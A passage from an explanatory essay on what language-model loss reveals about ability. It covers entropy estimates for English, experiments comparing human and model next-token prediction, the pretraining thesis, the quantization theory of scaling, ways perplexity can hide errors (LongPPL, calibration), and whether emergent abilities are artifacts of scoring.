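A player who bets a fraction b of their capital on the correct character multiplies the capital by 27b. Substituting this into the formula gives −(1/n) Σ log₂ b, which is the cross-entropy loss with the bets as probabilities. A player who always spreads the money evenly ends with their starting capital and scores 4.75 bits, while one who always bets half their capital on the correct character scores 1 bit.

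This estimate approaches the entropy as the text gets longer if the player knows the true probabilities, whereas Shannon's two bounds generally don't converge to the same value. With a real player, the estimate is an upper bound on the entropy. Cover and King obtained about 1.3 bits per character.

A language model can place the bets instead, and its loss is also an upper bound. In 1992, Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM got a bound of just over 1.7 bits per character with a model that predicted each word from the previous two. This bound was higher than the one from Cover and King's players because the model predicted less well than they did. The bounds from modern models are lower. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a loss of 2.56 nats per token, or 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character at the paper's figure of three to four characters per token. Chinchilla had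 already reached 0.667 bits per byte in 2022 on the general web pages in The Pile.

| Method | Bits per character | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing game (Shannon) | 0.6 to 1.3 | Lower and upper bounds on the entropy |
| Betting game (Cover and King) | about 1.3 | Loss of human players, an upper bound |
| Word model of Brown and colleagues | just over 1.7 | Loss of a model, an upper bound |
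| *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* | 0.9 to 1.2 | Loss of a model, an upper bound |
| Chinchilla on web pages | 0.67 | Loss of a model, an upper bound |
| Floor in the refitted Chinchilla formula | about 0.6 | An extrapolation, not a bound |

The value in the last row is converted from the 1.817 nats per token that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, at an assumed 4.5 characters per token. It depends on the formula holding for models far larger than any DeepMind trained.

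Some of the differences in the table come from the texts. Shannon found that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were harder to guess than ordinary literary prose. His alphabet had no capitals, digits or punctuation. Web pages contain boilerplate that a model can predict almost perfectly.

The amount of context also matters, and may be why nobody has found a single entropy value for English. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how the loss of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters changed with the length of the context. With 100 characters of context, the losses on web text were within Shannon's bounds. They were still falling slowly at 10,000 characters, although Shannon had thought the entropy levelled off at about 100. In 1990 the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg had argued from Shannon's data that the entropy per character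 keeps shrinking towards zero as the context grows. Scheibner and colleagues found the web results consistent with this, though the decline was much slower than Hilberg's analysis suggested. The loss on poetry was higher and did seem to level off. The lowest possible loss with unlimited context is therefore still unknown.

### People and models on the same text

For some years the most quoted figure for human performance was a perplexity of about 12 per word, from a 2017 paper by Xiaoyu Shen and colleagues. In a 2020 talk the computer scientist Steve Omohundro compared it with GPT-3's 20.5, which made GPT-3 look clearly worse than people. But the two figures came from different collections of text, and Shen's team had asked people to rate sentences from 0 ("clearly inhuman") to 3 ("clearly human"), not to predict words. The team then fitted a curve relating the ratings of several language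 models to their perplexities, and extended it to the ratings that human sentences received. They had to extend it a long way, because the best of those models was a small LSTM. At most, the figure of 12 estimates the perplexity at which a model's sentences would pass for human ones.

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research compared people with language models directly in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022). In their first experiment, 60 people worked through random web text and guessed each token, seeing the right answer before moving on. They got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right, while GPT-3 got 56%. GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every participant. Seven participants made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored only 26% to 32%.

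Tokens are an odd unit for people, which accounts for some of the gap. When the team counted only tokens that were whole words, people came much closer to the models. The team didn't know whether this was because the tokenizer had made the task harder for people or because the filter had removed rare names, which models predict better than people do.

The second experiment estimated human perplexity. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for every token, so the team asked for comparisons. Participants saw up to 120 tokens of text and two candidates for the next one, and chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that the first candidate was the real one. Enough comparisons determine a probability:

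h(y) = 1 / Σ h(x)/h(y), summed over every token x

For example, if someone thinks "tea" is three times as likely as "coffee" and rules out everything else, the ratios are 1 and 1/3, which add up to 4/3, so "tea" has a probability of 1/(4/3), or 75%. To avoid asking about the whole vocabulary, the team drew the false candidates from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, and weighted the answers to correct for how often the model would generate each candidate. They concluded from 1,640 comparisons by 54 people that humans had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small.

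This result depends on people stating probabilities accurately, which Shlegeris and colleagues acknowledge many can't do. Overconfidence on a few tokens is enough to ruin a perplexity score. The false candidates were usually plausible, so a player could gain by considering what GPT-2 would write. The team designed a scoring rule that removed this incentive, but some players found it hard to understand. The sample was also small, with 120 positions in the text. However, one known error favoured the people, because estimating a sum from a few sampled tokens tends to make the loss look too low, by up to half a bit in the team's tests. The team considered the gap between people and models much larger than that.

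Another objection is that readers may predict well without being able to report their predictions. Reading times avoid this problem, because people slow down at words they don't expect. Oh and Linzen (2026) observe that as language models have become better at predicting the next word, their probabilities have become worse at explaining how people read. They attribute this to current models predicting words much better than readers do. Their evidence doesn't require anyone to state a probability or learn a tokenizer, and it supports the same conclusion as Redwood's.

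People might do better with more practice, but Branwen's exception depends on a loss value that marks human ability, and we can't get one from ordinary readers. If small models from 2019 could already predict web text better than people, we learn very little about what a model can do from the fact that it has reached the human loss.

### Predicting as well as a person and writing like one

GPT-2 small predicted text better than the people it was compared with, but it wrote much less coherently. This is possible because a writer knows what they mean and needs only one good way to put it, while a reader predicting the text has to spread probability over all the ways the writer might have put it, and over names and facts the reader may never have heard of. Shlegeris and colleagues note that a model also predicts better by learning many regularities that don't affect whether a text is coherent.

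A reader's loss and a model's loss on the same text each consist of the text's entropy plus a divergence from the true probabilities. The model predicts better than the reader once its divergence is smaller, but its own writing becomes indistinguishable from human writing only when its divergence is close to zero. Suppose the entropy is 0.6 bits per character, a reader's loss is 1.3 and the model's is 1.0. The model predicts much better than the reader, but its loss is still 0.4 bits above the lowest possible. Over a 500-character paragraph, it gives the real text a probability that is on average 2²⁰⁰ times lower than a perfect predictor would give.

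*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, an essay on detecting machine text, shows how a judge could use such a gap. The judge knows both sets of probabilities, updates the odds of human authorship after each token, and decides once the odds reach ten to one. On human text, each token raises the logarithm of the odds by the per-token divergence, on average. The refitted formula puts Chinchilla 0.157 nats above the floor, so the judge would need about ln 10 / 0.157, or 15 tokens. To avoid detection for 1,000 tokens, a model would need to be within about 0.002 nats of the floor.

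Human judges are far weaker than this. In OpenAI's tests, people could tell short news articles by GPT-3 from real ones only about 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nostalgebraist warned against taking that figure to mean that every article was almost perfect. In his view, most looked like ordinary news, and a few failed in ways no human writer would. He gives a sample in which GPT-3 summarizes a Harry Potter film. Dumbledore dies but then turns up alive in hospital, and the summary becomes a cheerful film review. Prediction tests rarely expose such failures, because the model always continues from real text rather than from its own mistakes.

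### The pretraining thesis

Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the best-known argument that a low enough loss would require intelligence, and calls it the pretraining thesis. What people write depends on what they know about logic, cause and effect, history and each other. A model that lacks this knowledge will sometimes give too little probability to what they write, so its loss will be higher than it needs to be. Training to reduce the loss therefore rewards learning whatever the writers knew.

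Branwen illustrates this with rough figures for a model that predicts one character at a time. Guessing at random among all possible bytes gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. After that, improvements that matter a great deal to a reader hardly change the average. For example, in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random loses one bit on the pronoun, which is only 0.014 bits per character when averaged over the sentence's 73 characters. Forgetting over several paragraphs whether someone is alive raises the average by far less.

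The model learns common and easy patterns first, so more and more of its remaining errors are ones that take reasoning to avoid. Branwen summarizes this as "The last bits are deepest" and compares them to decisions in a person's life. Nearly everyone handles everyday decisions well, but a single bad choice among millions can put someone in prison.

The thesis as first stated relies on a weak human benchmark. Branwen wrote that people achieve about 0.7 bits per character, and that a model which matched them would have to understand everything. He later explained that he had rounded down from published estimates. Several of those were estimates of the entropy of English, which is the loss of an ideal predictor rather than a person. Cover and King did measure human loss, but their players only reached 1.3 bits per character. In 2022, Chinchilla went below 0.7 on web pages but still got a third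 of its MMLU exam questions wrong.

In a stronger version of the argument, Branwen imagines a model that predicts as well as a person "for every string", rather than on average, including exam answers, mathematics lessons and long arguments. To match an expert on every step of a new proof, a model would need much of what the expert knows. The same holds for a model with no divergence, since its continuations would be as good as those of the people whose writing it predicts. The Redwood experiments don't count against this version, because a model can beat people on average and still do much worse than they do on passages that require thought.

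Even so, Branwen wrote that the argument had never convinced him and felt like a magic trick, because it described a perfect predictor without showing that anyone could build one. There might not be enough text in the world, or models might use all their capacity to memorize facts. GPT-3 changed his mind because it had gained so many abilities over GPT-2 through scale. He wrote that the loss had fallen by about half, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits per token and the second, from OpenAI's scaling formula, is in nats. In the same unit, the loss fell by about a quarter. The smaller fall helps his case because it makes the gain in ability look larger for each unit of loss, but it also shows that he could relate ability to loss only loosely.

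### Abilities in the last sliver of loss

Nostalgebraist accepted most of this argument. He agreed that loss would keep falling with scale, that it might reach the entropy of text, and that a model that had learned every pattern in its data would have a large share of human abilities. Such a model could write a textbook on advanced geometry or play every part in a debate between leading economists. But he disagreed that affordable increases in scale would bring these abilities soon enough to matter.

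In his thought experiment, models gain most of the abilities people mean by human-level AI only in the last small drop in loss before it reaches its lowest possible value. That drop might be so small that developers would need a vastly larger validation set to tell a model that had made it from one that hadn't. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the amount of text, so detecting a difference ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much text.

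Everything in the pretraining thesis could be true in this imagined world. Loss would fall exactly as the scaling laws predict, and a perfect predictor would be as able as the thesis claims, but no model that anyone could afford to train would come near it. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, getting ten times closer to the lowest possible loss takes about 750 times the parameters and 540 times the data, or 400,000 times the computing power, and getting a hundred times closer takes more than 100 billion times the computing power. The thesis describes a model at the lowest possible loss, so separate evidence is needed to show at what loss each ability appears.

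Branwen found that evidence in the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Nostalgebraist, who had read thousands of samples from models of different sizes, thought larger models mostly made the same mistakes less often. He expected future models to be useful but no smarter in kind, and to remain weak at abstract reasoning. He no longer endorsed all of the draft by the time he published it, and the gold-medal scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad are hard to reconcile with his forecast. Those scores rule out the extreme case in which all the important abilities are out of reach, but the systems had also gone through post-training, so lower pretraining loss can't fully explain them. The thought experiment still applies to any ability that no model yet has, because we can't tell from a model's distance to the lowest possible loss whether the next small reduction will be enough.

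## How an average over all text hides particular abilities

Nostalgebraist's thought experiment requires an important ability to make almost no difference to the loss. This is possible because the loss is an average over all the text in the test. If we sort the text into kinds, such as recipes, court judgments and computer code, the average becomes

L = Σ fₖ × Lₖ

where fₖ is the share of characters that belong to kind k, and Lₖ is the model's loss on them. An improvement on one kind of text lowers the average only in proportion to how common that kind is.

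### Rare abilities and common habits

Suppose a model learns to work out the conclusion of an argument before the writer states it, and this helps it predict one character in 10,000. On those characters its loss falls from 4 bits to 0.5, so the probability it typically gives to the right character rises from 6% to 71%. Its average loss over all text falls by 3.5/10,000, or 0.00035 bits per character.

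Suppose the model also picks up a habit of style, such as where journalists tend to put commas, and this saves 0.05 bits per character on a tenth of the text. The average falls by 0.005 bits, about 14 times as much as it did for the first ability. Few users would notice the new habit, but it would show up far more clearly on a chart of the loss. A gap of 0.03 bits, the typical difference between Chinchilla and Gopher on The Pile, would take only six such habits, or more than 80 abilities like the first. The average alone doesn't show which of these a model has learned.

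The average also depends on how wrong the model is about each token. A token to which the model gave a probability of one in a billion has a loss of 20.7 nats, which adds 0.021 nats to the average over a text of 1,000 tokens. This is nearly as much as the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. Smith (2012), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language*, warned that such tokens can strongly affect perplexity, so researchers may put too much effort into how their models handle very rare words. He also recalled that researchers had mostly given up evaluating models by perplexity in the 1990s, when they found that lower perplexity did not correspond to fewer errors in speech recognition.

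### A smooth curve from abrupt gains

Branwen had guessed, in *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, that the smooth loss curve averages over many abrupt gains. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out a mathematical version of this idea. They call the smallest units of knowledge or skill *quanta*, and make three assumptions about them:

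- A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has learned.
- Models learn the most useful quanta first.
- The frequencies with which the quanta help prediction follow a power law. The k-th quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+α), where α is a positive constant.

In the simplest version, each token depends on a single quantum. The model's loss on the token is b before it learns that quantum and a afterwards. Once it has learned the first n quanta, its average loss is

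L = a + (b − a) × (share of tokens whose quantum it still lacks)

This share shrinks roughly as n^(−α), so the loss falls towards the limit a as a power law in n. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the model, and the loss follows a power law in parameters with exponent α. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model learns a quantum only after training on a certain number of examples that use it. Later quanta are rarer, so learning them takes more text, and the exponent for data is smaller, α/(1+α).

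The steps in such a curve would be too small to see. If α is 0.083, the exponent Michaud and colleagues measured on real language models, the first 2,400 or so quanta account for half of the possible reduction in loss. The 2,400th helps with about one token in 60,000, so learning it provides less than 0.002% of that possible reduction. The model would improve abruptly on those tokens, but its average loss would hardly change.

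The team tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 puzzles. Each input identifies one puzzle and supplies 100 bits, and the network has to determine whether the number of ones in three of the positions is odd or even. The positions differ from puzzle to puzzle, and some puzzles come up much more often than others, following a power law. When the team trained small networks, the loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped steeply. The networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency, and their average loss followed a power law. The experiment shows that abrupt gains can add up to a smooth curve, but it doesn't show that language has the same structure, because the team built that structure into the puzzles.

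### Evidence from language models

For evidence about language, Michaud and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of models of different sizes that the research group EleutherAI trained on The Pile. They recorded the loss of models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on each of about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. These near-zero losses added little to the average, most of which came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits.

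On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on a single quantum. On most tokens it improved at several sizes, which Michaud and colleagues suggest is because these tokens depend on many quanta. This makes the theory hard to refute, since a token that depends on enough quanta could have an arbitrarily smooth loss curve. The sharp drops are not conclusive either, because the team had only one training run for each size and couldn't rule out noise. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, and grant that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

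They also looked for quanta directly, using 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. They calculated how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on each token. If the same parameters matter in the same way for two tokens, the model probably uses the same mechanism to predict both. Grouping the tokens on this basis produced many coherent clusters, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. If the theory is right, the cluster sizes should follow a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The team measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

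This agreement is weaker than it looks. The expected value comes from fitting a plain power law to the whole loss, but the theory describes only the part above the floor. The refitted Chinchilla formula includes a floor and has an exponent of about 0.35 for parameters, which would give an expected value of −1.35, also within the margin of error. The two exponents describe very different learners, because at 0.35 the first four quanta would account for half of the possible reduction in loss.

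The theory also predicts too small an exponent for data. Given an exponent of 0.35 for parameters, it predicts 0.26 for data, but the refitted Chinchilla formula has 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The paper offers an alternative called the Domino model, which keeps the discrete skills but gives both exponents the same value. It presents this as closer to published results but doesn't claim that the model fully describes scaling.

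Researchers still use the idea of quanta. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a scaling law from it for developers who are short of text, reasoning that a model can't learn new rare skills by training on the same text again. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), Kangaslahti and colleagues recently found that splitting a language model's loss by groups of examples reveals breakthroughs that the average hides. The paper adds that a sudden improvement on one group doesn't prove that the model has acquired a single new mechanism, because it may have acquired several partial ones together.

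If the theory is roughly right, it offers a version of the rule that Branwen said nobody had. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text, since models learn frequent skills first. They expect benchmark scores to rise suddenly where a task depends on one quantum or on several of similar frequency. But a forecaster would have to know which skills make up an ability and how often each is useful, and nobody has such a list for breaking into computers or writing a good proof. Michaud and colleagues also acknowledge that the skills may build on one another, so frequency alone might not determine the order in which models learn them.

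### A model that mostly writes nonsense

A low loss doesn't even guarantee that a model usually writes sensible text. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, illustrate this with an argument about image models that they credit to van den Oord and Joni Dambre, and it applies equally to text. Take a model p that predicts documents very well and a model q that produces garbage, and combine them:

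mixture(x) = 0.01 × p(x) + 0.99 × q(x)

The mixture generates each document with one of the two models, chosen at random, so 99 documents in 100 are garbage. But it gives any real document x a probability of at least 0.01 × p(x), so its total loss on x is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, higher than p's. For a 1,000-token document, that is at most 0.0046 nats per token, less than a fifth of the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

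The same mixture can also make a model's samples look better. If q reproduces documents from the training data, 99 in 100 sampled documents will look perfect, and the loss will again rise by no more than 4.6 nats per document. Theis and colleagues conclude that log-likelihood, which is the loss with its sign reversed, is largely independent of how good a model's samples look. They recommend testing a model directly on its intended use.

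The mixture would work much better in practice than its samples suggest. Most people give a language model some text to continue, and with a real prompt the mixture shifts almost at once to the better of its two models. Suppose q picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, for a loss of 10.8 nats per token, while p has a loss of 2 nats. A typical first token is then about 6,600 times as likely under p as under q. The odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of q, but after one token they are about 67 to 1 in favour of p. Nearly all of the mixture's extra loss comes from the first token or two, and after that it behaves like p. Theis and colleagues make the same point about tasks such as filling in missing parts of an image, where mixing in a bad model changes almost nothing.

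The example therefore shows that a model can have a low loss and still produce mostly poor samples without a prompt, but it doesn't show that such a model could be useless when given a task. Even without a prompt, one document in a hundred is good, which may be enough for a user who can draw many samples and pick the best.

### A wrong copy at almost no loss

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result about models whose task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. If a model can confidently copy the start of one endless string, however long that start is, then at every sufficiently large length there is another string that it copies wrongly with almost the same loss.

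The proof relies on a theorem by Pasten and colleagues (2025), which applies to transformers that generate text one token at a time and encode each token's position with numbers within fixed bounds. Most current language models meet these conditions. When two inputs have the same length, end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of places, such a model gives nearly the same probabilities after both. Veličković and colleagues take a very long string that the model copies correctly and flip one bit. The model's probabilities hardly change, so it writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. They assume that the model always outputs the more likely bit and that its probabilities never fall below a fixed minimum, which limits how much a single mistake can raise its perplexity.

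The loss on the wrong copy is low because averaging divides the loss from the mistake by the length of the string. Suppose the model gives the flipped bit a probability of 0.001 and each of the other bits 0.999. With 1,000 bits, the loss is (6.9 + 1.0)/1,000, or 0.0079 nats per bit, and the perplexity is 1.008, close to the minimum of 1. With 100,000 bits, the loss per bit is 0.00107 nats on the altered string and 0.00100 on the original. The mistake still adds at least 0.69 nats to the total loss, since the model gives the flipped bit a probability below one half. Averaging also weakens the training signal. Veličković and colleagues show that the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the parameters, shrinks towards zero on the string the model gets wrong.

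They tested the prediction on Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's smaller language models, by asking it to copy strings of only zeros and strings of zeros ending in a one. As the strings got longer, Gemma's probabilities for the two became more alike. It still copied zeros with high probability at most lengths, but its probability of correctly copying the final one collapsed. Yet the losses on the two strings moved closer together. The measurements were noisy, partly because Gemma can't count reliably and sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early. A small transformer they trained only to copy bits showed the same pattern.

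The theorem establishes that some such string exists at each length, but not how often a model will encounter one. How much this matters in practice depends on the task. A wrong word in a long summary may do no harm, but a wrong character can stop a program from running, and the average loss doesn't account for this difference.

### Confidence and accuracy

Averaging over a long text is only part of the problem, according to Veličković and colleagues. The loss on a single answer can also favour the less accurate of two models, because it depends on confidence as well as on correctness. They study a simplified case in which a model answers questions with two options and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. If a fraction A of its answers are right, its loss is

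L = −A ln c − (1 − A) ln(1 − c)

Suppose model A is right 80% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 0.80, for a loss of 0.50 nats. Model B is right 85% of the time but gives its answers a probability of 0.97, for a loss of 0.55 nats, so it looks worse although it makes fewer mistakes. Model B's loss is only 0.03 nats on each correct answer but 3.5 nats on each wrong one. At this confidence, it would need to be right 86.5% of the time to match model A, and the required accuracy approaches 100% as its confidence approaches 1.

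Choosing the model with the lower loss can also mean choosing the less accurate one. A model that is right 80% of the time but assigns its answers a probability of only 0.60 has a loss of 0.59. A model that is right 75% of the time and assigns its answers a probability of 0.75 has a lower loss, 0.56.

Model B's problem is overconfidence, which its developers can correct without changing any of its answers. They can recalibrate the model by measuring how often it is right on some questions with known answers and adjusting its probabilities to match. Once model B gives its answers a probability of 0.85, its loss is 0.42, well below model A's. In this simplified setting, loss always ranks recalibrated models in order of accuracy if they do better than chance.

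| Model | Accuracy | Probability given to its answers | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 85% | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| B, recalibrated | 85% | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| C, calibrated | 80% | 0.99 on half the questions, 0.61 on the rest | 0.36 |

Recalibration is only a partial answer, because real models are more confident about some questions than others. Model C in the table makes more mistakes than model B, but its confidence is lower on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Its loss is the lowest in the table, even though the recalibrated model B is equally well calibrated. Someone who can check the doubtful answers might prefer model C, while someone who has to act on every answer would prefer model B. The loss measures how much information the probabilities carry, which is useful but different from accuracy.

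Recalibration is also difficult because it requires known answers for the kind of input the model will face. Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to tell whether the number of ones in a string was odd or even, using strings of up to 16 bits, and saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps. On new strings of the same lengths, copies with lower loss tended to answer better, and the correlation between loss and F1 score, a measure of correct classification, was −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, copies with higher loss tended to answer better. The copy with the best answers had one of the highest losses and was among the most confident. Training pushes a model towards well-calibrated probabilities on text like the training text, because these minimize the loss. Overconfidence is therefore a more serious problem when someone measures loss on unfamiliar text.

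### Averaging over the tokens that matter

If the average hides an ability because few tokens depend on it, one remedy is to average over only those tokens. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies this remedy to the ability to use information from far back in a long text. Developers had often cited low perplexity on long documents as evidence that their models could handle them. The paper compares several models' ordinary perplexities on government reports with their scores on three sets of long-context tasks. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so a useful measure would have a correlation close to −1. The correlations were −0.11, 0.31 and 0.33.

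One of these tests, LongEval, shows why. A model reads a long list of lines, each with a name and a number, and then must report the number on one line. Most of its answer is a set phrase that repeats the question, and only the number requires looking back through the list. For the two models the team examined, perplexity on the number closely tracked accuracy across different input lengths, but perplexity on the rest of the answer had almost no relation to accuracy.

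Ordinary text doesn't come with the important tokens marked, so Fang and colleagues had a capable model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, find them. It predicted each token twice, once with the whole preceding text and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. They counted a token as a key token if it passed two tests:

- ln p(token, given the full text) − ln p(token, given the recent text) > 2
- ln p(token, given the full text) > −2

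A token passes the first test if the distant text makes it at least 7.4 times as likely, a gain of 2 nats. It passes the second if the model gives it a probability of at least 13.5% with the full text, which excludes tokens that remain hard to predict. On LongEval, where the researchers knew the right answers, the two tests separated the numbers from the other tokens with 98.2% accuracy. In the government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens gained more than 2 nats from distant text.

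LongPPL is the perplexity of a model on the key tokens alone. Restricting the average in this way changed the correlations dramatically:

| Test | Ordinary perplexity | LongPPL |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench, mostly realistic tasks such as summarization | −0.11 | −0.97 |
| LongEval, finding a line in a list | 0.31 | −0.85 |
| RULER, artificial tasks such as finding a hidden fact | 0.33 | −0.83 |

The correlations on LongBench remained high when the team used other models to choose the key tokens, including one with only 8 billion parameters. The correlations were only −0.43, −0.21 and −0.17 when, instead of using a strict cut-off, the team kept all tokens but gave more weight to those that benefited from distant text.

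A second experiment makes a coincidence less likely. Fang and colleagues trained the model Llama-2-7B further on long books, giving extra weight to tokens that depended on distant text. After 100 steps it answered 46% of the LongEval questions correctly, compared with 24% after 100 steps with the ordinary loss. The gain on the more realistic LongBench was only 0.6 points, and the extra predictions made each step require considerably more computation.

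*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the context length lowered the loss on more than 40% of tokens in almost every setting. This is compatible with the result from Fang and colleagues that only a few tokens matter, because they counted only large gains. Small gains on many tokens can together outweigh the large gains on the few tokens that reveal whether a model can find a fact.

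Ordinary perplexity also predicts long-context scores better when the models are more alike. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes an experiment in which Lu and colleagues used several methods to extend the context of one model, Llama-2-7B. Across the resulting versions, ordinary perplexity on the government reports correlated significantly with scores on long-context tasks. The failure that Fang and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to differences between their models in style and knowledge of ordinary facts, which affect perplexity regardless of how well a model handles long contexts.

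LongPPL falls about as smoothly as ordinary loss as models train for longer on long texts. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, measured it in 109 training runs with models of 31 million to 821 million parameters. They fitted a formula like Chinchilla's with separate terms for model size, ordinary training and training on long texts. When they fitted it without the largest models, it predicted the logarithm of those models' LongPPL with an average error below 2%. The fitted floor was below zero, which is impossible for a loss, so the formula can't hold indefinitely. They also tested one of the models on RULER, and its scores kept improving as training on long texts continued.

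These successes depend on choosing tokens that suit the ability being measured. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared measures for judging different ways of reasoning step by step, using Gemma-3 4B and fairly short texts. Two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, while ordinary perplexity had 0.82. Fang and colleagues could pick out useful tokens because they already knew what ability they wanted to measure and had a model that possessed it. A forecaster interested in an ability that no model has yet could not find the tokens this way.

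## Why task scores can jump while loss falls smoothly

A model can gain an ability with almost no change in its average loss, because few tokens depend on that ability. Even on a single test, the loss on the right answers often falls steadily from one model to the next, while the share of questions the models get right stays near chance and then climbs steeply. Researchers disagree about how much of this climb reflects a change in the models and how much comes from the scoring rule.

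### GPT-3's arithmetic

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On a chart of scores against model size, the scores stay near chance up to some size and are much higher beyond it.

GPT-3's arithmetic is a standard example. Ganguli and colleagues (2022) reported that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Loss fell smoothly over the same range. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), repeats these scores.

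It is unclear where the ability begins, even for this example. Wei and colleagues say that three-digit addition and subtraction emerged at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit sums at 175 billion. But Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022), a blog post about their paper, describes GPT-3's multi-digit addition as roughly random up to 13 billion, and a score of 8% fits either description. OpenAI also had no version of GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the scores can't show whether the ability appeared suddenly or grew steadily in between.

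A score at chance is weak evidence that an ability is out of reach. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3's architecture or training objective caused the failure. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters but none of the major design changes they had suggested, later scored above chance.

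### One wrong token spoils the answer

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that such jumps come mainly from the scoring rule. Many tests give a point only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent of one another, it gets all T tokens of an answer right with probability

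p^T = e^(−T × loss per token)

For an answer of 20 tokens, per-token accuracies of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 give whole-answer accuracies of 0.12, 0.36 and 0.82.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token, in nats | Average number of wrong tokens in 20 | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2 | 12% |
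| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 82% |

From the first row to the third, the model's per-token error rate falls by 60%, but its task score barely rises above zero. A small test would hide some of this small gain. With 100 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.70 would score zero more than 90% of the time.

The same calculation makes the addition scores look much less abrupt. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93%. Per-digit accuracy then rises by about 19 points per doubling in size between the first two models and 13 points per doubling between the last two. The calculation is rough, since many of the sums have four digits and one wrong carry can make two digits wrong. Still, it suggests that the ability was already improving substantially before 13 billion parameters.

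Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes aren't independent, which matters when converting a loss into a score. Suppose every answer is 20 tokens long, and one model gives each correct token a probability of 0.90. Another gives each correct token a probability of 1 on half the questions and 0.81 on the rest. Both have an average loss of 0.105 nats per token. If they pick tokens at random with these probabilities, the first gets 12% of the answers right and the second gets 51%. So even the average loss on a task's own answers isn't enough to calculate the score. We also need to know how the mistakes are spread over the questions.

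### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They had the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same outputs in two ways. Exact scoring, which counts only fully correct answers, produced a jump on answers of four or five digits. The models improved smoothly with size when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. The team also generated enough additional test questions to detect very low scores, and found that even the smallest model beat chance under exact scoring.

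Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that uses 39 main scoring rules. The abilities that Wei's team had labelled as emergent appeared under only four of these rules, and two rules accounted for more than 92% of them. One gives a point when the model's answer matches the correct answer exactly, and the other when the model gives the correct multiple-choice option the highest probability. The evidence is weaker because the paper doesn't compare this share with how often BIG-Bench tasks use the two rules. The most common rules would account for the most jumps even if the choice of rule had no effect. The team also produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

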